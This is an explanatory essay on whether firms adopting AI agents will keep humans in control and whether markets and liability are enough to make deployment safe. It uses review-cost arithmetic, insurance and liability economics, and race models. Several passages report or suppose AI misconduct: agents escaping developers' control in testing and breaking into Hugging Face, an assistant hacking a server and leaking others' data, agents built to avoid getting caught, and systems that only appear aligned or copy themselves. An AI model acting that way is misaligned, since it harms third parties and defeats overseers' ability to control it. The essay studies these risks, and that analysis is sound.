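# Will organisations that adopt AI keep humans in control, and are market incentives enough for safe deployment?

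## The claim that businesses will keep AI under human control

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) means any arrangement that lets people limit, watch, correct or stop an automated system. It has become a practical matter for businesses as they adopt AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other software or in the world. An agent may book travel, move money or edit a company's database. The developer builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Air Canada, for example, was the deployer of the chatbot that answered customers' questions on its website, regardless of who wrote the software.

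Law partly determines whether people stay in control of AI. In the United States, for instance, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. In much ordinary office work, the firm decides how closely to monitor its software, and monitoring adds salary costs and slows the work. Whether people stay in control there depends a good deal on whether it is profitable for the firm.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that businesses will usually keep AI under human control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They cite factory work as a precedent, since people who once did the manual labour now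 monitor assembly lines, program machines and deal with breakdowns. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They also think regulation can and should strengthen both organisations' ability to keep humans in control and their need to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer this prediction as the median outcome and attach no probability to it. It applies to a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but not meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

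### What has to be true

The argument is brief, and it works only if five things hold in the industry concerned:

1. Errors are costly.
2. The deployer bears the cost.
3. The deployer can see the risk.
4. Control is affordable and works.
5. Rivals who skip control do not win.

To show that the cost of errors restrains businesses, Narayanan and Kapoor point mainly to delays. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last. Of about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, so a system has to work reliably on small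 tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. This reasoning is strongest where a single error is expensive. A wrong travel booking costs far less than a car crash, and a firm that loses little from each mistake has little reason to pay for supervision.

Who bears the cost depends largely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the airline argued to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay. A company that expects such rulings has a financial reason to find faults before release, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)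 makes this case for liability.

Firms often don't pay for the harm they cause to others. An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the firm's accounts. For example, when a factory lets its waste run into a river, the people downstream lose their fishing. AI agents can produce externalities too. The Business Times takes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a Singaporean working group of lawyers and technologists. A personal assistant agent has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, finds the server down for maintenance, and hacks it to get her data. The hack succeeds but also leaks other people's personal information. Those people had no contract with the user or any of the companies behind the agent, and a court would struggle to decide which company should have foreseen the harm.

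The law on AI liability is moving in more than one direction. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk*, a column for security professionals, notes that software vendors have long disclaimed liability through "as is" licences. It adds that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive now covers AI and that American courts have begun to let product liability claims against AI companies proceed. Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani note in an article for AIhub that the EU has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability.

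Even a deployer that will have to pay for any harm may be unable to judge a product's safety as well as its seller can, a problem economists call information asymmetry. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool sold by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs in its training had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor think the episode helps explain why AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous, but it also counts somewhat against their view, since hospitals were using the tool despite the flaw.

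The main modern evidence in the 2025 essay is a comparison of four self-driving car companies, in which the safer companies were largely the more commercially successful ones. Narayanan makes a different argument about office work in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a Persuasion interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He divides most cognitive jobs into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that somebody is accountable for. He says AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing because the deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved.

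Mounk replied that existing companies need somebody to blame when things break and find it hard to reorganise, whereas corporations built around AI from the start might replace much of that human judgement. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who share his view of the pace of change. His evidence comes from an industry still made up mostly of existing firms, so it is a limited guide to how firms built around AI will behave. He has also made a partial concession on incentives. *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, which he wrote with the economist Gabriel Unger, attributes the field's bias towards full automation partly to economic incentives, though it adds that a small but growing number of businesses have turned towards human-AI collaboration after disappointing attempts to automate.

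### What counts as control

Whether businesses can afford to keep control of AI depends on what control means. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two extremes. One is to rely on alignment, which means trying to train a model to act as its developer or user intends, and in effect leaves safety decisions to the AI. The other is human-in-the-loop control, in which a person approves each action before it takes effect. They see only a limited role for either and place more hope in the approaches in between.

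| Form of control | How it works | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The system proposes an action and waits for approval | Every time |
| Escalation | The system hands over cases that look uncertain or risky | On those cases |
| Monitoring | People or software watch the system as it runs | When it departs from expected behaviour |
| Audit | Reviewers check how well the system meets its stated goals | Before launch, at intervals, or both |
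| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically when they cross a safety threshold | In setting the threshold, and after the stop |
| Fail-safe | A malfunctioning system falls back to a safe state | In designing the fallback, and after the fault |
| Least privilege | The system can reach only the data and tools its task requires | When granting access |

Some of these safeguards are old. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Least privilege is a standard principle of computer security. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes they notice late.

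Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human-in-the-loop control, in which a person approves every action, uses up most of what automation saves. They expect that either the reviewer will start rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without checking it, or a competitor with a less safe system will take the business. They therefore expect markets to preserve human control but eliminate its strictest form. This is consistent, but their view depends heavily on cheaper forms of control, which must be good enough to prevent the expensive errors and cheap enough that firms keep them.

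Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, shows how a firm might vary human oversight by task. According to Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework*, the framework uses the example of Dayos, a company that sorted IT support tickets into three groups: agents handle 60% alone, a person signs off on another 30%, and agents may not touch the remaining 10%. The framework also calls on organisations to audit how often their reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds is probably not reading it.

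Such a broad definition of human control makes the prediction easier to fulfil. A company with an annual audit and an automatic stop would meet the definition even if nobody checked on its agents for months at a time. Any fair test has to examine which forms of control firms keep and whether those controls catch the errors that matter.

In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' control during testing, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They said known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The admission does not directly overturn a prediction about airlines or hospitals, because both firms were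 acting as developers and the incidents happened during testing, a stage that had received too little attention in the 2025 essay. But if companies with this much expertise left known precautions unused, the existence of workable controls is weak evidence that a less expert deployer will adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. They also say that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

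### The exceptions they grant

Even in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed only that market forces would be adequate "in many cases", with safety regulation needed where they were not. They accept that arms races can occur, in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight and reckless companies drive out careful ones. They say such races were common in older industries because companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety and customers could not judge the danger. To address these races, they propose sector-by-sector regulation.

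Very large accidents are another exception. A careless firm normally goes out of business, but it could do enormous damage first. The essay's example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The authors answer that such concentrated power is a bigger problem than the accident, and that policy should spread that power out. They also consider a small deployer whose agent escapes and copies itself. They treat this case as a question of misalignment and regard its catastrophic form as speculative.

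Markets also work badly where nobody can trace a harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble it and others to resemble transport, where blame is easier to assign. They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

These concessions weaken the claim considerably. In an arms race, rivals who skip control do win, at least for a time, and a deployer faces no consequences for a harm that nobody can trace. The remaining claim covers only uses of AI in which mistakes are visible and expensive, and the deployer has to bear them. The essay gives no estimate of what share of AI use these make up, and much of the disagreement with its critics depends on that share.

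### Rival views

Some writers think markets will keep AI under control without new rules. A 2024 column in SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, held that market forces, competition and public opinion, rather than presidential directives, would make AI governance a business imperative because companies want to protect their brands. The economist Robin Hanson gives the courts a larger role. According to the explainer *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways...*, he expects competition and liability to limit the harms of AI as they already limit those of companies. For example, the victim of a malfunctioning household robot would sue the manufacturer and buy another brand. The explainer objects that this works only while AI systems stay within the legal order. Like Hanson, SC Media prefers financial accountability to detailed technical rules, but it wants the law changed so that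 vendors can no longer disclaim all responsibility for foreseeable harm.

Others expect competition to remove human control. *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent*, a 2026 NDTV Profit column, argues that a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, so people give up control voluntarily because delegating makes economic sense.

A third position is that markets fail in predictable cases. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the market, liability and regulation give AI companies incentives to act responsibly, as they do companies in other industries, but that these incentives appear to be weaker for AI companies. In a talk, *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, Amanda Askell said that where information asymmetries or other factors weaken the incentives,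 competitive pressure can push spending on safety below the level that would be best for society. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), illustrates the extreme case with a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage using a model from a developer worth $800 billion.

The last group is more sceptical of human oversight than of market incentives. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that the phrase "human in the loop" can give false reassurance, because a person who cannot understand a system or intervene in time may have very little control over it yet remain legally responsible. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, likewise argue that the myth of autonomous AI hides the human labour behind it and exposes those workers to liability. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about rubber-stamping,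 but unlike this group, they believe audits, monitoring and automatic limits can provide control that a tired reviewer cannot.

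## When human control pays for a single company

Suppose a telephone company puts an AI agent in charge of changes to customers' accounts, and its managers have to decide whether a clerk should approve each change before it takes effect. The agent makes an error, such as cutting off the wrong customer, with probability p. An error does total harm H, of which the company bears a share s through refunds, fines and lost custom. Without a clerk, the company expects to lose p × s × H on each change. A clerk costs c per change and catches a share d of the errors, so with a clerk the company pays c and still expects to lose (1 − d) × p × s × H. Managers who care only about profit will compare the two totals, which gives a simple rule:

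Review pays when p × d × s × H is greater than c.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on five conditions, and these symbols cover four of them: errors are costly (H), the deployer bears the cost (s), the deployer can see the risk (p), and control is affordable and works (c and d). The fifth condition, how rivals behave, is left out because the rule is for a single firm.

The figures in the table are hypothetical. In every row, a clerk catches 80% of errors, each error causes $500 of harm and each review costs $4.

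| Situation | Error rate (p) | Company's share of harm (s) | Value of a review to the company | Value to society | Does the company review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 100% | $8 | $8 | Yes |
| More accurate agent | 0.5% | 100% | $2 | $2 | No |
| Others bear most of the harm | 2% | 25% | $2 | $8 | No |

Dropping the clerk makes sense for everyone when the agent is more accurate, because $4 of labour would prevent only $2 of harm. In the case where others bear most of the harm, the agent is as error-prone as it was at the start, so a review still prevents $8 of harm. But the company gets only $2 of that benefit, so it drops the clerk anyway. A company that bears all the harm reviews whenever the error rate is above 1%, while one that bears a quarter of it reviews only when the rate is above 4%.

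The rule supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view where agents are inaccurate and mistakes are expensive. It also implies that companies will stop requiring human approval as agents improve, unless the harm from each error grows too. That could happen, because a company may well trust a more accurate agent with bigger decisions. If the error rate falls by three quarters and the sums at stake quadruple, a review is worth as much as before.

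### What a review costs and catches

The cost of review includes correcting errors as well as the clerk's time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who delegate tasks to AI, adds the cost of redoing the task whenever a check finds an error. If each correction costs the telephone company $50, corrections add 80 cents to the average cost of a review at a 2% error rate. The model also allows some checks to be more thorough than others. A quick look finds the obvious mistakes, but finding the rest may require an independent recalculation or an expert's opinion, so each further gain in d tends to cost more than the last.

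If review is too expensive, a company can also choose not to use AI for the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking limits deployment more than the error rate does. Copying figures out of a form takes much longer than checking them, so a tool that copies them can save money even if a person reviews everything. When checking a judgement takes nearly as long as making it, full review cancels the saving. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because a firm that can't afford to check an error-prone system may decide not to use it. But it will do so only if it bears enough of the harm from errors, since otherwise it can use the system without checking.

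The clerk also decides how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate interests, and the worker's may favour a lighter check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how software reviewers weigh the effort of reading a long set of changes against the consequences of missing a defect. If those consequences feel remote, skimming is rational even for someone who means to be careful. A company may therefore pay c for a review and get a much smaller d than it expected. Experiments have measured how many errors reviewers catch, but the 80% used here is only an assumption.

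Managers also need a fair idea of p, which is hard to get for rare errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) cites a statistical rule of thumb: if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The telephone company would need about 300 error-free changes to show that its error rate is below 1%. If an error would do $5 million of harm, all borne by the company, a $4 review would be worthwhile at any error rate above one in a million. Showing that the rate was lower would take about three million error-free trials. Few deployers could run such a test, so for the most serious errors they have to rely on the developer's claims or on guesswork.

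### Volume, sampling and monitoring

Cheap automation also leads companies to take more actions. Suppose the telephone company's agent makes 10,000 changes with a 2% error rate, and a clerk reviews them all. The agent makes 200 errors, and the clerk misses 40. The company then buys the better agent, which has an error rate of 0.5%, stops reviewing its work and uses it for 100,000 changes. Although the new agent makes errors a quarter as often, 500 errors now get through, and the total harm rises from $20,000 to $250,000.

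Most of that increase comes from volume, since the harm per change has risen only from $2 to $2.50. Reviewing all 100,000 changes would cost $400,000 and prevent $200,000 of harm, so a company that bears the full cost of its errors is right not to review them all. The additional changes may be worth far more than the harm they do, but a company that bears only a quarter of the cost has no reason to check. Either way, regulators and the public may see many more accidents even though every company has followed the rule correctly.

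The rule treats all actions of one kind alike, so a company following it would review all of them or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment where Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts and could look up the correct figures one line at a time. In almost every review, the model checked every line or none, and it switched between the two near the point where both would take the same expected time, according to the figures in its prompt. At an error rate where a full check would take 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30, the model checked every line in 54% of reviews. The experiment covered only one model, which had been told these times, so it is not direct evidence of how people behave.

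Partial review makes more sense when errors spread, for instance when an agent bases later actions on an earlier mistake that nobody caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, and g a measure of how strongly spreading adds to that harm. The total cost per action is lowest when the unreviewed share equals (c − h) / (2gh), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In the book's example, h is a third of c, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. Without spreading, the same company would review nothing. The model is conceptual and has not been estimated from data.

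Sampling can pay because it can reveal a change in the error rate. It is no better value than full review for catching individual errors, since checking a random 2% of actions cuts both the cost and the number of errors caught by 98%. In the telephone company's case, sampling 2% of 100,000 changes costs $8,000 and catches about eight errors, worth $4,000. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5% at the start of the batch. Without sampling, the agent makes 4,500 additional errors. With sampling, reviewers catch an error every 1,250 changes instead of every 12,500. If the company stops the agent after five catches within 10,000 changes, it will typically stop after about 6,000 changes and 280 additional errors, avoiding roughly $2.1 million of harm. Sampling is worth its net cost if the chance of such a failure is above about one in 500 per batch. For a company that bears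 a quarter of the harm, the chance has to be above about one in 75.

Monitoring can also direct the clerk to the riskiest actions. If a cheap automatic check flags 10% of the changes, and those contain 80% of the errors, the error rate in the flagged group is 4%. Reviewing a flagged change is then worth $16, compared with $2 for an average change. Reviewing only the flagged changes costs the company $40,000, compared with $400,000 for reviewing them all, and lets 180 errors through, compared with 500 if nothing is reviewed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives an invented banking example of such a check. Software misreads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in, a second program detects that the running balance no longer adds up, and the record goes to a person. The proposed system uses a rule much like the one above to send documents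 to reviewers, though nobody has yet tested it in use.

These calculations give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for controls between full approval and none. A company that has good reason to abandon human-in-the-loop control may still have good reason to sample and monitor. But the benefit of all these controls shrinks as s falls. Even in the flagged group, a company that bears a quarter of the harm gains only $4 from a $4 review.

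### Losses larger than the firm

A company that is legally liable for all the harm it causes may still bear only part of it, because it can't pay out more than it has. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) points out that somebody with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since its own loss stops at $100 million. It might also spend too little on the plant's safety.

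The problem is clearest with rare disasters. A firm with $20 million in assets might have AI agents with a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a monitoring system that prevents 80% of such disasters is worth $80,000 a year to society. But the firm can lose only its $20 million, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year, and the system would save it $1,600. If the system costs $30,000 a year, the firm won't buy it. If the same expected harm came from 200 errors of $500 each, the firm would have to pay for all of them and would buy the system.

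In the review rule, s is 2% for the disaster and 100% for the small errors. The evidence that companies learn from costly mistakes comes mostly from mistakes they survive, so it tells us little about disasters. A larger company can pay for more of the damage, but not always enough. In Dean Ball's example of a cyberattack, even the $800 billion developer could pay for at most 16%. A large company can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

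A firm's incentive to take care depends partly on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence gives a firm with limited assets the stronger incentive, because proper care removes its liability instead of just making a payment less likely. Suppose the firm in the example had $350 million, so its expected loss was $35,000 a year. Under strict liability, the monitoring system would save it $28,000, less than the $30,000 price. Under negligence, the system would save it the full $35,000 if the courts treated such monitoring as proper care, so the firm would buy it. A firm with $20 million would refuse under either rule. Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money, whereas salaries and software use up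 assets that would pay the victims. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the comparison between the two rules depends partly on this assumption.

Firms with few assets have less reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can check whether a utility has installed a safety device and set the premium accordingly. It may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators, and a fully insured utility then has less reason to train them. The same probably holds for AI. An insurer could confirm that a system has an automatic stop more easily than it could tell whether a reviewer reads what she approves.

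Lawmakers can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such requirements can also exclude some firms whose activities would be worthwhile. This drawback is relevant to the choice between liability and direct regulation.

### When the developer and the deployer are different companies

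The discussion so far has assumed that one firm both pays for safety and bears the cost of accidents. In practice, a deployer often buys its AI model from a developer, and each may hope that the other will make it safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this relationship with one developer and at least two competing deployers. The deployers could be, for example, travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot may give bad advice about cancellation terms, as Air Canada's did about bereavement fares.

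The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and competition sets the prices.

At each step, the companies know what happened before and anticipate what will follow. Among the companies, accidents directly hurt only the deployers, who lose reputation or face regulatory penalties. The developer gains from safety indirectly, because deployers will pay more for a safer model.

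Safety in this model means extra training data. If the developer collects n units and a deployer collects k, the deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the safety penalty and β is how quickly training reduces that penalty. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data suits a deployer's business less well than the deployer's own data. Each deployer targets the level of safety that maximises its profit and makes up any shortfall left by the developer.

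Tsoy finds that competing deployers set this target higher than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. A deployer that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. Those captured sales benefit the deployer but add nothing to the industry's total. With five deployers whose products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a small cut in a deployer's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that deployer as to the whole industry. This is an argument for market incentives, because competition increases safety in this case.

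The result is easy to overstate because it compares deployers with a cartel that maximises joint profit. Adding rivals lowers each deployer's target because every firm sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer. Tsoy also compares the deployers' spending with the level that is best for companies and customers together, leaving aside harm to customers from accidents. The deployers exceed that level only when competition is intense, and they fall short of it in the example with five deployers.

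The developer's incentive is weaker because it receives only part of the benefit that its spending brings to every deployer, since it pays for the training first and bargains over fees afterwards. If it captures half of the gains through a subscription fee, ρ is one half and deployers still do some safety training themselves, the formulas imply that it collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The deployers would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, so no such deal emerges.

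In that situation the deployers make up the difference, so the products are just as safe, but the industry spends more than necessary on safety. Customers get a less safe product only if the developer, properly paid, would have exceeded the deployers' own safety target. Transferring part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer does not help, because the developer would raise its fees to match. Additional liability strengthens the incentive but also cuts the profits that pay for safety, and it raises overall safety only if training can prevent most of the accidents.

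Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. The model covers modest errors that become rarer as training data grows, so no company faces a loss larger than its assets. Tsoy also assumes that the technology doesn't give any firm a large enough advantage to drive the others out of business. In the model, harm that brings the deployer no penalty or loss of reputation doesn't affect anyone's decisions. In an appendix, Tsoy adds such harm to the measure of welfare and finds that the best level of safety spending could rise or fall, because safer products are cheaper to supply and sell more, and no amount of training prevents every accident.

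The model also omits human supervision. A company pays for training once, however many customers it serves, but pays a clerk to review every action, so only training becomes cheaper per sale as sales grow. The model therefore supports the view that deployers will pay to reduce small, visible errors, but gives less reason to think they will do so by keeping people involved. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) extends the question to a whole economy, where firms can pay to verify what their agents do but ignore their own contribution to a shared risk.

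### Keeping a person to take the blame

A company may also keep a person in the loop because that person can take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. Her second case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot returned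 control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

Blame changes the calculation for the telephone company. Suppose a clerk approves every change without catching any errors, but having the clerk there cuts the company's share of the harm from 100% to 50%. At a 2% error rate and $500 of harm per error, the clerk saves the company $5 per change and costs $4. The company would keep the clerk even though its customers would be no safer. It might even prefer a clerk who worked faster by reading less of each change.

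How often companies reason this way is unclear. Elish writes that a moral crumple zone can arise "accidentally or intentionally", but she studies how the public assigns blame, so her evidence doesn't show that companies use one as a deliberate strategy. The law also limits the strategy's usefulness, because employers are generally liable for harm their employees do at work. Blaming a clerk may protect a company's reputation, but it usually won't save the company from paying damages. The strategy is more useful when the person in the loop isn't the company's employee, such as a doctor who relies on a supplier's diagnostic tool or a customer who has to click "approve" before an agent spends money.

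Sometimes the manufacturer does get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced them to the software. Elish thinks operators are most exposed to blame straight after a dramatic accident, before anyone has had time to examine the machine.

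## What competition and shared risks do to human control

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep a safeguard that costs the company more than it saves. Suppose the telephone company faces a 2% error rate, $500 of harm per error and a $4 review by a clerk that catches 80% of errors. If the company bears a quarter of the harm, each account change costs it an average of $2.50 without the review and $4.50 with it. A monopolist that wanted to prevent the harm could absorb the extra $2. In a competitive market, a rival that drops the review can undercut the company and take its customers, even though each $4 review prevents an average of $8 of harm.

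If companies bear all the harm, competition favours the company that reviews changes. A change then costs $6 with review and $10 without it, so a rival that skips review has to charge more. But if customers would pay $5 extra for a change that takes effect immediately, the unreviewed service wins even when its owner pays for every error. On these figures that is a good outcome, because the speed is worth more than the $4 that review would save overall.

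Competition alone doesn't make the loss of human control harmful. It does so only when companies don't bear all the harm they cause, or when some harm appears only if many companies hand over control at once.

### Giving up control one step at a time

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a scenario in which humans lose control of AI without anyone deciding to give it up. Companies check an agent's work carefully at first, but stop to save time after months or years of finding nothing to correct. Their instructions then become vaguer. After a year of giving an agent detailed briefs for advertisements, a company may just ask it for a new campaign based on what worked before. Open-ended goals require wider permissions, so companies give the agent access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse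 to loosen control lose business to those that do.

Hendrycks calls the story hypothetical and speculative, but its early steps are what the review rule predicts as an agent's error rate falls. The later steps are harder to justify, because a year of producing good advertisements is poor evidence of how an agent will handle a bank account. A manager under pressure from a rival may still accept that evidence.

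Hendrycks's larger argument is that natural selection will act on AI agents themselves. Natural selection needs variation, a way for traits to persist from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. He thinks AI agents will meet these conditions because companies will adapt them to different jobs and copy the designs that do best. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told never to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it is unlikely to be caught. If the second agent makes more money, companies will tend to copy it, even if none of them wants a dishonest agent.

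The comparison with evolution is limited because people can choose which agents to copy, much as farmers breed animals for docility. If police and courts reliably catch offenders and fine them more than they profited, law-abiding agents do better. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* itself discusses regulation and constraints on agents' behaviour as countermeasures. But people can select only for what they can observe. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which people restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be pursuing goals of their own. The model allows for systems that only appear aligned and systems that copy themselves through channels people don't control.

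Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the danger itself to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control", because a company that can't follow what its agent is doing runs a greater risk of accidents. This argument is convincing for the telephone company that pays for all its errors, but much less so for the one that pays for a quarter of them. The check also works better for frequent accidents than for rare ones, which may not happen until the company has already given its agent broad permissions.

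Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that adoption is slow in consequential tasks, which gives regulators time to act. Electric power made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that comparison because it ignores how many hours people use AI and how much more a computer cost. A count of users is also weak evidence of adoption in consequential tasks. Still, they accept that regulation would be harder if adoption outran it. Even if adoption is slow, that only delays the process Hendrycks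 describes.

### When accurate AI is the problem

The hardest argument for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer applies even if AI makes no mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour, so companies have to attract both workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits likewise has less reason to listen to its citizens.

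Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that let AI make investment and supply decisions, perhaps so far behind that they can't compete at all. They add that employers must pay taxes on wages and obey labour laws, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. That would weaken human control even in a company that wanted to keep it, because people who never learned to do a job will struggle to check an AI's work.

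Suppose an AI agent replaces a purchasing manager, makes fewer mistakes than she did and follows its instructions. The company has no business reason to bring her back. If most companies do the same, people may lose influence over the economy, but that loss is an externality that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The cost of errors, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on, gives companies no reason to prevent it.

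On the other hand, the company's owners still control the agent in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor mean. The people who lose influence are mainly those who neither own nor run companies, at least until owners and managers delegate their own decisions too. Narayanan and Kapoor count such harms, including inequality and the concentration of power, among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. They doubt that these risks threaten humanity's existence, though, and attribute them to people using AI for their own ends.

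Kulveit and colleagues give little direct evidence for the later steps of their argument. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. Their conclusion depends on that forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

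### A race to finish first

Competition can be harsher among developers than among deployers, because a developer may believe that only the first to finish will matter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

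A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Each team therefore has to weigh safety against its chance of winning.

The table shows the chance of disaster under these rules when e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

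| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know everyone's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

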